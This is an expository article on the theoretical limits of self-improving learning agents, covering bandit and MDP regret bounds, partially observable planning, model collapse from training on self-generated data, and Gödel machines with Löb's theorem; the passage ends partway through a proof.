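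The remedies are also harder to apply to self-modification. A mentor helps only if the mentor knows which edits are safe. Similarity between the old and new programs is a poor guide to safety. Changing a learning rate from 0.001 to 0 alters a few characters and stops all learning, while translating the whole program into another language may leave its behaviour unchanged. A pessimistic agent would avoid being the first to try any new kind of edit, even one that would improve it.

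## How fast the gap to optimal can close

Asymptotic optimality does not guarantee that an agent will perform well by any particular time, and without assumptions about the environment, the agent's error can fall arbitrarily slowly. If the environment has a known finite form, however, theorists can calculate a minimum regret that applies to every learner, including one that rewrites itself, and compare it with the regret of existing algorithms.

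### Two slot machines

Suppose one slot machine wins on 60% of plays and another on 50%, and a player doesn't know which is which. After n plays of each, the observed win rates differ by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.49/n). For the better machine to be ahead 95% of the time, 0.1 must be about 1.64 standard deviations, which takes 133 plays of each machine. Because the noise in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the number of plays needed to detect a gap of Δ grows in proportion to 1/Δ². If the win rates were 51% and 50%, it would take about 13,500 plays of each machine.

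A cleverer test cannot avoid the need for this many plays. If a machine's win rate is p, the average evidence per play against a rate of q is the relative entropy between the two, kl(p, q). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, note that this lies between 2(p − q)² and (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)]. Unless the rates are extreme, the evidence per play is therefore proportional to the square of the gap. For rates of 50% and 60% it is 0.0204 nats, so moving from even odds to 19 to 1 takes about 144 plays. An agent that compares two versions of its own program by their noisy results likewise needs many more trials as the gap between them shrinks.

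A player trying to win as often as possible faces a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each machine is an "arm" and each play of a worse machine adds its gap to the regret. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on how often a strategy must play worse machines. It applies to any strategy whose number of such plays grows more slowly than any positive power of T, the total number of plays, whatever the win rates are. In the long run, such a strategy must play each worse machine with win rate μ at least about ln T / kl(μ, μ*) times, where μ* is the best win rate.

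The logarithm arises because the player has to guard against the possibility that the 50% machine really wins slightly more than 60% of the time. If it did, m plays could still produce the same poor results with a probability of roughly e^(−0.0204m), and a player who then gave up on the machine would lose an amount proportional to T. To keep regret low in that case, the player must keep testing the machine until this probability is about 1/T, which takes ln T / 0.0204, or 49 ln T, plays. If the machine really does win only 50% of the time, this testing uses 677 plays in a million and loses 68 wins, or 1,015 plays in a billion and loses 102.

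The upper confidence bound (UCB) method comes close to this limit. It adds a bonus to each machine's observed win rate, larger for machines it has played less, and plays the machine with the highest total. For the 60% and 50% machines, the best upper bounds on its regret approach 5 ln T, and the lower bound is 4.9 ln T. The gap is wider when wins are rare. For machines with win rates of 1% and 0.1%, the upper bounds approach 56 ln T, and the lower bound is 1.3 ln T. A variant called KL-UCB, which calculates its bonus from relative entropy, comes arbitrarily close to the lower bound, which is smaller than UCB's upper bound by a factor of about 42. No program that meets Lai and Robbins's condition can do better than the lower bound in the long run.

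### The worst gap

The logarithmic bound holds for fixed machines as T grows. If an opponent can choose the win rates after learning T, the regret is much larger. The worst gap between the best machine's win rate and the others' is one just too small for the player to detect, since larger gaps are easy to find and much smaller ones do little harm. With K machines and about T/K plays of each, that gap is around √(K/T), and missing the best machine on most plays gives a regret of about T × √(K/T) = √(KT).

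For K = 10 machines and T = 1,000,000 plays, √(KT) is 3,162 wins, and the worst gap is about 0.3 percentage points. The constant multiplying √(KT) is much less certain than the rate. The standard proof of the lower bound has a factor of 1/20, so it guarantees only that the worst-case regret is at least 158 wins. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) proves that a method called MOSS has a regret below (K − 1) + 17√(KT), or about 53,800 wins. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) explains that MOSS removes an extra factor of √(log T) from the bound for a common form of UCB by giving smaller bonuses to machines it has already played many times.

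Knowing the problem's structure can reduce regret more than a better bonus can. If the player knows that the win rates are 60% and 50% but not which machine has which, regret can stay below a fixed limit of order 1/Δ however long the player continues. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) proves that this is the best possible order, and that regret still grows logarithmically if the player knows only the gap. Faster computers don't change these limits, because they are measured in plays, not calculations. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) proves a similar bound for learners that query noisy rewards, and concludes that unlimited computation and memory could improve on its method only by logarithmic factors.

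### Worlds with states

In a finite Markov decision process, actions also change the state of the world, which the agent can see. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any algorithm there is such a process with regret of at least order

√(DSAT).

T is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions available in each state. D is the diameter, the average number of steps the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. If D is finite, the agent can reach every state from any other, so it can't get permanently trapped.

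An example shows why D appears. Suppose a generator gives a reward of 1 per step while it runs and stops with probability 1/D at each step. The agent can try to restart it from any of S adjoining control rooms, each with A levers. One lever works with probability 1/D + ε, and the rest work with probability 1/D. Each pull provides about Dε²/2 nats of evidence, and the agent must divide its pulls among SA levers. Ignoring constants, it therefore can't find the better lever in T steps if ε is below √(SA/(DT)). Using that lever would raise the share of time the generator runs by about Dε/4, so when ε is near this threshold, an agent that misses the lever loses total reward of order T × D × √(SA/(DT)) = √(DSAT).

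With 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 40, this comes to 2 million over 100 million steps, or 2% of the largest possible reward, again ignoring constants. Jaksch and colleagues' own algorithm, UCRL2, had an upper bound of order DS√(AT), which is 126 million for the same numbers. That is more than the agent could earn in total, so the bound guarantees nothing at that point.

Later work narrowed the gap, partly by replacing D with the bias span h, which never exceeds D. The bias span is the most that a better starting state can add to an optimal agent's total reward in the long run. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) presented the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time, needs no advance knowledge of h and reaches the optimal order √(hSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. However, its guarantee reaches that order only after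 an extremely long "burn-in" period. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) shortened this period. The table gives the figures for S = 100, A = 10 and h = 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Burn-in formula | Steps before the bound reaches the optimal order |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2, from Jaksch and colleagues | None | Never |
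| PMEVI-DT, from Boone and Zhang | h¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ | 10¹¹⁰ |
| FOCUS, from Zamir and colleagues, h unknown | h²S³A | 10⁹ |
| FOCUS, h known | hS³A | 10⁸ |

The proofs require these periods, but the algorithms may do well sooner. The improvement in the guarantee came entirely from better algorithms and analysis. Some of the remaining regret is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove that an agent that doesn't know h must incur additional regret of at least order h²SA. They also show that regret hardly grows with T in a deterministic process, so the √T in the general bound comes from noise in the transitions.

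Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, studied an agent that doesn't have to travel, because a simulator gives it a fresh random outcome for any action in any state. To find a policy whose average reward is within ε of optimal, except with probability δ, the agent needs a number of samples of order

SAD log(SA/δ)/ε².

With the same S, A and D, and with ε and δ both 1%, this is about 4.6 billion samples, ignoring constant factors. The simplest approach is to estimate the transition probabilities from the samples and then plan as if the estimates were exact. The number of samples it needs is of this order. The matching lower bound applies to agents that decide in advance how many times to sample each action, so for these agents a better algorithm can improve only the constant in the worst case.

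An agent can still close the gap faster when its environment has structure that the worst case lacks. Suppose the 100 states are ten rooms, each in ten colours that make no difference. An agent that knows this can treat them as ten states, which lowers √(DSAT) by a factor of about 3.2. An agent that doesn't know whether the colours matter first has to learn that they don't.

### A lock that gives no sign of progress

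Hidden states can make learning much slower. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a combination lock in which only one sequence of actions leads to a reward. One wrong action puts the agent in a bad state for the rest of the episode, and the good and bad states produce identical observations until the end.

Suppose the lock has ten buttons and a code of 12 presses. There are 10¹² possible codes, and each failed attempt rules out only one, so an agent needs half a trillion attempts for an even chance of opening it. An agent that knew the code would open the lock every time, so every failed attempt counts as excess error. In general, the number of attempts needed to learn the code grows exponentially with its length.

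If a light showed after each press whether the agent was still on track, the agent could find the code one button at a time and would fail at most 108 times. Even an unreliable light would still let it do this. Suppose the light is green 60% of the time when the agent is on track and 50% of the time when it isn't. The agent can try each button 1,000 times at the first position, keep the one that is followed by green most often, and repeat this at each later position. This takes 120,000 episodes and finds the whole code with a probability above 99.9%.

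The unreliable light makes the lock "weakly revealing", a condition that Liu and colleagues define using a matrix of the probabilities of each observation in each hidden state. The matrix's smallest singular value, α, must be above zero, so different mixtures of hidden states always produce different distributions of observations. For the light, α is about 0.1, and for the silent lock it is zero. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the regret of an algorithm called OMLE grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by a polynomial in 1/α and the size of the problem. OMLE keeps every model that fits its data nearly as well as the best one, and follows the optimal policy of whichever remaining model predicts the most reward.

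Liu and colleagues also cover cases in which a single observation is not informative but the next m observations together are. They construct worlds in which any learner needs at least about Aᵐ⁻¹ episodes, because it must guess several actions correctly before it sees anything informative. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the optimistic approach to a learner whose opponent adapts to its behaviour.

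If all codes are equally likely, rewriting the program cannot reduce the average number of attempts needed to find the silent lock's code. If the code has structure, a program could exploit it. For example, if the agent knows that the code repeats a pattern of three presses, only 1,000 possibilities remain. The agent could also look for an action that produces a better signal, such as listening to the mechanism, but the environment has to provide one.

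### When the model is known but the plan is hard

An agent with an exact model of its environment has nothing to learn, but limited computation may still prevent it from working out what to do. If the agent sees the state, it can plan in a finite Markov decision process in polynomial time. If it doesn't, the best action may depend on its whole history of actions and observations. With four actions and two possible observations, there are about 10¹⁸ histories after 20 steps.

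Belief states summarise the history exactly, but there are infinitely many of them, and an adequate grid can be exponentially large. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that optimal planning in partially observable processes is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that some of those problems take exponential time. According to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), even finding the optimal value to within a fixed error is PSPACE-hard, and in some cases the optimal policy probably has no short description.

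Good sensors make planning easier. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, assume that a decoder guesses the hidden state from the current observation alone and is right with probability at least ρ in every state. The robot with the 80% sensor meets this condition with ρ = 0.8, and at least one of its last five guesses is correct with probability 99.97%. If the planner could identify the latest correct guess, it could ignore all earlier history. Since it can't, it keeps a probability distribution over when that guess occurred. That distribution, together with the recent history, is usually enough to approximate the belief.

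For a fixed ρ, this method takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture, is true, no algorithm can be substantially faster across all such problems. The method is still far from practical. With ten each of states, actions, observations and steps, an allowed error of 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the bound is about 10²⁹ operations even if we set its unknown constants to 1.

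The silent lock shows how much the difficulty of planning can differ from the difficulty of learning. It has only two possible hidden states at any moment, so a decoder that guesses between them at random is right half the time in each, which makes the lock decodable with ρ = 0.5. Planning is trivial for an agent that knows the code, but learning the code takes an exponential number of attempts. Conversely, OMLE can learn from a modest number of episodes, but Liu and colleagues say it is computationally inefficient because it must solve hard planning problems.

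A better program can therefore improve planning a great deal without new evidence, by using faster methods, accepting approximate plans or exploiting special structure. But if the usual conjectures about computation are true, no program can plan quickly in every partially observable world.

### Worlds that keep changing

The results so far assume that the rules of the world stay fixed. Suppose instead that the win rates of K slot machines change over time, and compare the player with someone who always knows which machine is currently best. The expected difference in their winnings is the dynamic regret.

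If the rates stay constant except for sudden changes that divide the T plays into L equal stretches, each stretch is a new bandit problem with a worst-case regret of order √(KT/L). The total is of order √(KLT). If the rates drift instead, the relevant measure is V, the sum over all plays of the largest change in any machine's win rate. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives a lower bound of order

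(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The proof divides the plays into periods of length τ. In each period one machine is better than the rest by √(K/τ), which is just too little for the player to detect reliably, and the best machine then changes. The regret per play is of the same order. Shorter periods increase it but use up more of V, the allowed amount of change, so τ can be no shorter than about K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3). For ten machines, a million plays and V = 1, the bound on total regret is of order 21,500, compared with 3,162 for machines that never change.

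Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, showed that an algorithm can match the best rates in T, L and V for both kinds of change without knowing L or V in advance. For Markov decision processes that change abruptly and restart every H steps, *DARLING* (2026) proves a lower bound of order √(SAH³NT), where N is the number of changes.

If the total change V stays small as T grows, the regret per play still tends to zero. But if the world changes at a steady rate v per play, then V = vT, and the bound on regret per play becomes (Kv)^(1/3), which doesn't depend on T. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) concludes that long-run average optimality can't be achieved in that case.

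This is because old evidence becomes misleading. Suppose a machine's win rate drifts by v per play, and a player estimates it from the last n plays. The estimate has a random error of around 1/√n and may be out of date by around vn. Using more plays reduces the first error but increases the second. The best compromise is n = v^(−2/3), which leaves an error of about v^(1/3). If the rate drifts by one in a million per play, the player should use about the last 10,000 plays and will still be wrong by about one percentage point. If the drift were a thousand times slower, the error would be only ten times smaller.

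Zhang (2026) shows in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that even without noise, a player must still check machines that might have improved while nobody was playing them. Suppose one machine always pays 0.5, while another pays 0.2 until it jumps to 0.8, with a chance of one in 1,000 on each play. Checking the second machine every m plays loses 0.3/m per play, and waiting between checks loses about 0.3 × (m/2)/1,000 per play. The total loss is smallest when m is about 45, at about 0.013 per play until the jump. Zhang also finds that when noise is low, a player who doesn't know how much the world will change can do worse than one who does.

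Whether this permanent loss counts as excess error depends on what information the informed policy is given. If the environment's description includes the full schedule of changes, the informed policy can follow it, so the whole loss is excess. If the changes are random, even a policy given their probabilities must check the second machine, so part of the loss is unavoidable. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Auto-Regressive Temporal Dependency* (2022) studies win rates that move randomly at every step, and proves that the dynamic regret per round doesn't converge to zero for any algorithm. When two machines are nearly tied, one random movement can change which one is better before the player has any evidence of it.

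A better program can discard old evidence at the right rate, check neglected options at better times and learn any pattern in the changes. If win rates follow a daily cycle, for example, the win rate at a given hour is the same every day, so an agent that models the time of day can use evidence from previous days. When the changes follow no pattern, the agent has to rely on recent evidence, and a better program cannot make that evidence arrive faster.

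## Improvement without new observations

If an agent stops observing and rewrites itself instead, how much it can improve depends on whether its errors come from missing evidence or from poor use of the evidence it has recorded.

Information theory limits the gain. The mutual information I(W; X) between an unknown W and data X is the average amount by which seeing X lowers the entropy of W. Let W be the environment, X everything the agent has observed, and Y anything it computes from X, possibly with the help of coin tosses. The data-processing inequality is

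I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

To prove it, split the information in X and Y together in two ways:

I(W; X, Y) = I(W; X) + I(W; Y | X) = I(W; Y) + I(W; X | Y).

Given X, the computed Y adds nothing about W, so I(W; Y | X) is zero. The last term can't be negative, and the inequality follows. Y can be a revised estimate, a million simulated observations, or the agent's whole program after a thousand rewrites. (If the builder put knowledge of the environment into the first program, that program counts as part of X.)

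### A better use of the same data

Suppose a dispenser pays out after a random delay, equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum, and the robot must estimate that maximum from 100 recorded delays. Its first program doubles the average delay, which gives a typical error of 1/√300, or 5.8%, of the true maximum.

A rewritten program computes the exact posterior. The likelihood of the data under a candidate maximum θ is proportional to 1/θ¹⁰⁰ if θ is at least as long as the longest recorded delay, and zero otherwise. The posterior therefore depends on the recorded delays only through the longest one, and with a prior that favours no particular scale, the best estimate is about 1% above that delay. The typical error falls to 1/101, or 1.0%. The first program would have needed about 3,400 delays to do as well.

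The rewrite adds no information about the dispenser. It improves the estimate because doubling the average discarded most of the information in the delays, while the posterior uses all of it. The robot can't repeat the gain, because no rule can guarantee a smaller typical error from 100 delays for every possible maximum. Simulating more delays doesn't help either. If the robot's estimate is 1% too high and it generates a million delays from its own model, the same calculation gives a result within about one part in a million of that estimate, so it is still about 1% too high.

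### When the agent already knows the rules

Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player can always win by leaving a multiple of four. A program can discover this from the rules alone, by working backwards from the end or by playing against itself. The rules fully describe the environment, so all of the program's excess error comes from computation.

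AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess using only the rules and self-play. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that standard information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because a short program can generate all its training data. They answer that the standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computation. For an observer with limited computation, having a description of AlphaZero's algorithm is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of processor-hours.

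Computation sometimes produces something worth learning. In one experiment, language models had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, where each cell's next state depended only on itself and its two neighbours. Under one rule the models learned the answer almost at once, under a second they made no progress, and under a third they kept improving as they used more computation. All three rules are equally short, and the irreducible error is zero in each case.

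Similarly, a learner can invent theorems, attempt to prove them and train on the attempts that pass Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Lean's verdicts add no information in the sense of the inequality, since anyone with its code and enough time could compute them, but a learner with limited time may still learn something new from them.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran such a loop for 200 rounds on 3,323 problems. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model tried to prove theorems, a second invented easier problems related to the unsolved ones, and a third scored the invented problems for relevance and clarity. The first copy eventually proved more of the original problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts at each. Exact checking was not enough by itself, because Lean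 can verify a proof but cannot test whether the theorem was worth proving. Without the third copy, the second drifted towards convoluted statements, more than 80% of which had conclusions of the form "this or that", and these did not help with the original problems.

Suppose a game uses a die that may be loaded. An agent can use self-play with a simulated die to find the best strategy for that simulated die, after which more self-play won't improve the strategy. To learn how the real die falls, the agent needs results from actual rolls.

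Even in programming, where a computer can check results, some questions have no fixed answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short Python programs and predict their output. A filter admitted programs to the training pool only if they ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Accuracy rose from 14% to about 70% with the filter, even when the model's only reward for prediction was agreement among its own 16 answers. Without the filter, programs with unpredictable outputs filled the pool and accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward compared each answer with the program's recorded output.

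The researchers repeated the test in a small language in which every program has exactly one result. Comparison with the true output kept accuracy near its starting level of 53% without any filter, but rewarding agreement still lowered it, to 38% in one run and 18% in another. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found a related pattern in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers: self-improvement was strongest with formal verifiers and weakest when models assessed themselves.

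### Learners trained on their own output

Suppose a dispenser gives a reward with probability 80%. A program estimates this rate from 100 rounds, simulates 100 more at the estimated rate, makes a new estimate from the simulated rounds alone, and repeats the process. On average, each estimate p equals the one before it. But the expected value of p(1 − p) shrinks by 1% with each new estimate, so the estimate eventually gets stuck at 1 (with probability 80%) or 0 (with probability 20%). When there are many possible outcomes, rare ones tend to vanish first. An outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and once the program assigns it probability zero, it can't appear in later simulations.

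In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of decline in language models and other generative models trained on their predecessors' output, and called it model collapse. They published a version in *Nature* in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes their two stages, in which models first lose the rare parts of the original distribution, and later their output becomes narrow and stops resembling the original data.

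Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the decline comes from throwing the old data away. A simple average shows why this matters. Let v be the variance of the error in an average of n real observations. If each generation uses only n observations simulated by the last, every generation adds an independent error of variance v, and the total after t generations is tv. If the program instead keeps the original data and everything simulated since, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the pool and moves the average only 1/t as far. The total variance is then

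v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. After 100 generations, the typical error is ten times the original under replacement and 1.28 times under accumulation. Apratim Dey and David Donoho found the same factor in a wide range of statistical models in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024).

The share of real data in the growing pool still tends to zero. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but is not necessary. A program can avoid collapse without improving, however. In this example, a program that kept its first estimate and simulated nothing would have had a smaller error than either of the others.

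*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disputes this conclusion, arguing that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Suppose 0.1% of a growing dataset comes from a source whose average is wrong by 1. The dataset's average stays wrong by 0.001 however large it grows. This error is bounded, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues require, but consistency requires it to shrink to zero.

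Both sides expect collapse when each generation's data completely replace the previous generation's, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls it inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a minimum rate of drift for Gaussian distributions under replacement, but adds that even 1% real data changes this result. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) identifies a limit to accumulating data instead of replacing it. For learners that first select which variables to use and then fit a model to them, keeping all the data protects against collapse only if the selection step retains the variables that matter.

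Self-training can improve a model at first and later make it worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, followed a language model that wrote its own mathematics questions and used majority votes among its answers as the answer key. Its accuracy on separate test problems reached 43.0% in round 4 but fell to 28.9% by round 15. In round 2, the model solved 74% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but a single attempt was right only 42% of the time, so training could still make correct answers more frequent. By round 15, eight attempts solved only 56% of the problems, and the average number of distinct correct solutions had fallen from 2.7 to 1.4.

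Voting also fails when the voters share their mistakes. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 programming tasks, and a majority of the agents failed on 23 of them. More votes from the same family would probably confirm many of the same errors.

### Zenil's argument against closed loops

Zenil (2026) concludes in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that language models cannot improve themselves indefinitely by training on their own output. In his setup, a share αₜ of the training data at step t comes from the true distribution P, and the rest comes from the current model Qₜ. He assumes that αₜ tends to zero as the system becomes autonomous.

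One of his theorems covers a loop with no outside data, in which repeated sampling loses diversity, as in the dispenser example. Another follows the model's mean m, where μ is the true mean:

mₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)mₜ + αₜμ + noise.

If α stays fixed, outside data keep moving the mean back towards the truth. Even with α at 1%, the typical error stays below about 7.1 times the noise from one step if the model starts close to the truth. As αₜ tends to zero, this correction weakens and the errors build up. Zenil also applies the data-processing inequality to the chain P → Qₜ → Qₜ₊₁ and concludes that self-training can't increase the model's information about P.

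The drift theorem depends on this loop's synthetic data coming only from the latest model and on the noise staying the same size at every step. Neither condition holds for a learner that accumulates data. Its share of real data also tends to zero, yet its error stays bounded, so a vanishing share of real data does not by itself imply collapse.

Outside feedback breaks the chain altogether. Suppose the model proposes something, a test in the world returns a result F, and training uses both. The inequality then becomes

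I(P; Qₜ₊₁) ≤ I(P; Qₜ, F),

and the right side can exceed I(P; Qₜ). Each yes-or-no result can add at most one bit. To identify the right one of a million equally likely candidates, an agent needs about 20 bits, and self-training supplies none of them.

Zenil exempts systems in which a formal, executable environment encodes the truth, such as board games and proof checkers. He argues that reinforcement learning fails elsewhere because it would need a perfect verifier. This claim is too strong, because repeated readings can compensate for independent errors. A majority of seven readings from the robot's 80%-accurate sensor, for example, is wrong only 3.3% of the time. His objection is stronger when errors repeat, as when a test suite always omits the same case or a judge is trained on the model's own output.

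He also claims that a learner can escape the inequality by using a universal prior. But the prior is the same in every environment, so it carries no information about which environment the learner is in. It may still help the learner use its data well if the environment is simple. In a later version of the paper, he concedes the point and describes his methods as "not exceptions to information conservation".

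That version includes two experiments with a class of 11,250 programs that print binary sequences. In the first, a small neural network saw 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64 with 54% accuracy. Averaging the predictions of every program in the class that fitted the same 16 bits raised the accuracy to 75%. Part of the gain came from computation and part from knowledge of the class, which the network lacked. Accuracy stayed below 100% because several programs fitted the same bits.

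In the second experiment, the learner started with eight bits and added one more in each of 14 rounds. Its final accuracy was 54% when it supplied the new bits itself, 99% when the true program supplied them at random positions, and 100% when the learner could query the position it was least certain of. In all three cases, the learner's hypothesis fitted every bit it had accepted, so a check for internal consistency could not have shown that the learner was learning nothing when it supplied its own bits.

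### What a bounded score implies

Suppose every round of revision raises an agent's expected score by some positive amount ηₜ, and the score can't exceed 1. If the agent starts at V₀, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

The gains must therefore tend to zero. An agent that starts at 0.4 can have at most 60 rounds in which it gains 0.01 or more. The proof doesn't depend on how much data the agent has, so it also applies to an agent with an endless supply of new observations.

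The bound does not determine where the agent levels off. An agent that starts at 0.4 and halves its gain each time will level off at 0.6 if its first gain is 0.1, but will approach the optimum of 1 if its first gain is 0.3. Gains also don't have to shrink steadily, since a large one can follow a thousand small ones.

A bounded score can also hide large changes in ability. If an agent's success rate on single steps rises by just 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 0.004% to 37%, assuming errors are independent.

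The limit on an agent's improvement may also change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues consider coding agents that keep the same model but rewrite the tools, tests and prompts around it. They suggest that these rewrites can expand the set of changes the agent can reach, although they assume that the frozen model still sets a final limit. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it. In their data, gains shrank over four rounds of revision, and the amount of code changed declined over the course of 401 real development sessions. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools show the same decline, so its cause can't be inferred from this pattern alone.

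Bailey and colleagues estimated a ceiling by fitting a curve to the share R of problems solved after C attempts:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/[1 + (C′/C)ᴮ].

R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C′ is the number of attempts at the midpoint, and B sets how quickly the curve rises. The formula always levels off, so a good fit is weak evidence that a plateau exists. The fitted curve for ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems leveled off, but self-play passed its estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Both methods used the same problems and the same checker, so the lower ceiling was a limit of the training method.

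## Proving that a self-modification is an improvement

A rewrite can make an agent use its evidence better or waste it, so the agent needs a way to tell good rewrites from bad ones before it gives up its old program. The strictest test is a mathematical proof that the new program is better. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that changes itself only when it finds such a proof.

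### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two pieces of software, and a rewrite can replace either. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability and several more specific ones:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Reward axioms give the value of each input and the cost of each action and computation.
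- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond, for example to some set of probability distributions.
- Initial-state axioms contain the machine's own starting software, including the proof searcher. (This isn't circular, because a program can contain code that prints the whole program.)
- A utility axiom defines the goal, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

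The searcher tests short programs that write proofs line by line. Each new line must quote an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record what the machine has just read from its own memory. Sensor readings stored there can therefore serve as premises. Shorter programs get more of the search time. If a program 30 binary digits long would find a proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most about four billion times f steps. That factor is enormous, but it doesn't depend on how hard the theorem is, and the machine may later reduce it by rewriting the searcher.

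Each proof-writing program can also propose a rewrite. The searcher is looking for a "target theorem" of the form

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁),

where u is the utility. When the machine finds a proof of one, it checks that t₁ has not passed, changes a switch bit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ and hands control to the new code, which may overwrite all of the old software. The proof only has to establish which side is larger. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment it takes, even if nobody can calculate either utility.

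### What "globally optimal" means in a noisy world

Randomness enters through the utility, which is an expectation:

u = E_μ[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | present state].

Here μ is the probability distribution that governs the environment, and T is the end of the machine's life. A rewrite can pass the test even if bad luck could make it turn out worse. But the axioms may not determine μ, in which case a proof has to hold for every μ they allow.

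Suppose the robot with two doors is a Gödel machine whose first program always follows the sensor. Its axioms state only that the readings are right either 80% or 20% of the time, depending on the wiring. Any finite record of readings is possible under both wirings, so the evidence never rules out either one. Always following the sensor is the best policy if the wiring is normal, so no rewrite that acts differently can be proved better. If an installer has swapped the wires, the robot will still be wrong 80% of the time, however much evidence it collects.

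An extra axiom that gives each wiring a prior probability of 50% solves this problem. Over a long life, a program that keeps a tally of right and wrong readings has an expected value of nearly 0.8 per round, compared with 0.5 for always following. The machine can prove this by ordinary calculation.

Requiring a proof of the target theorem also helps prevent hasty rewrites. After one wrong reading, this robot expects 0.68 per round from always reversing and 0.32 from always following. Suppose the searcher proposes a rewrite that always reverses and deletes the searcher. The alternative is to keep running the present software, which may soon find the tally program. If it would, and the robot has many rounds left, the target theorem for this rewrite is false, and a machine with sound axioms will not prove it. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalises this point to any switch the machine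 makes. If the axioms are consistent, the switch has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

"Globally optimal" therefore describes a choice between switching and waiting, judged by the machine's own axioms, and does not mean that the machine's value approaches the optimal value V*. The theorem holds trivially for the robot without a prior because it never switches, yet that robot loses 0.6 per round. A machine whose axioms include a dogmatic prior could prove that it should never explore.

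Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments the machine can never prove any target theorem, and that a real machine also misses improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find. He replies that humans can't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. This underestimates humans, who often adopt a change on statistical evidence alone.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its own proofs

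According to Schmidhuber, a proof of a target theorem also covers every later rewrite that the present one affects. This is hard to prove because the machine usually can't list the rewrites that a smarter successor will make. The machine could instead try to argue generally that the successor will act only on what it proves and that whatever it proves is true, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this argument when the successor uses the same axioms.

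Write □X for "the system proves X". Löb's theorem applies to any consistent or inconsistent system that contains ordinary arithmetic. If the system proves □X → X, it also proves X. The derivation uses a self-referential sentence L, which the system proves equivalent to □L → X:

1. From the definition of L, the system proves □L → □(□L → X), and therefore □L → (□□L → □X).
2. It also proves □L → □□L, because it can verify its own proofs.
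3. Together these give □L → □X. With the assumption □X → X, they give □L → X.
4. That last statement is equivalent to L, so the system proves L. It therefore proves □L, and from that it proves X.

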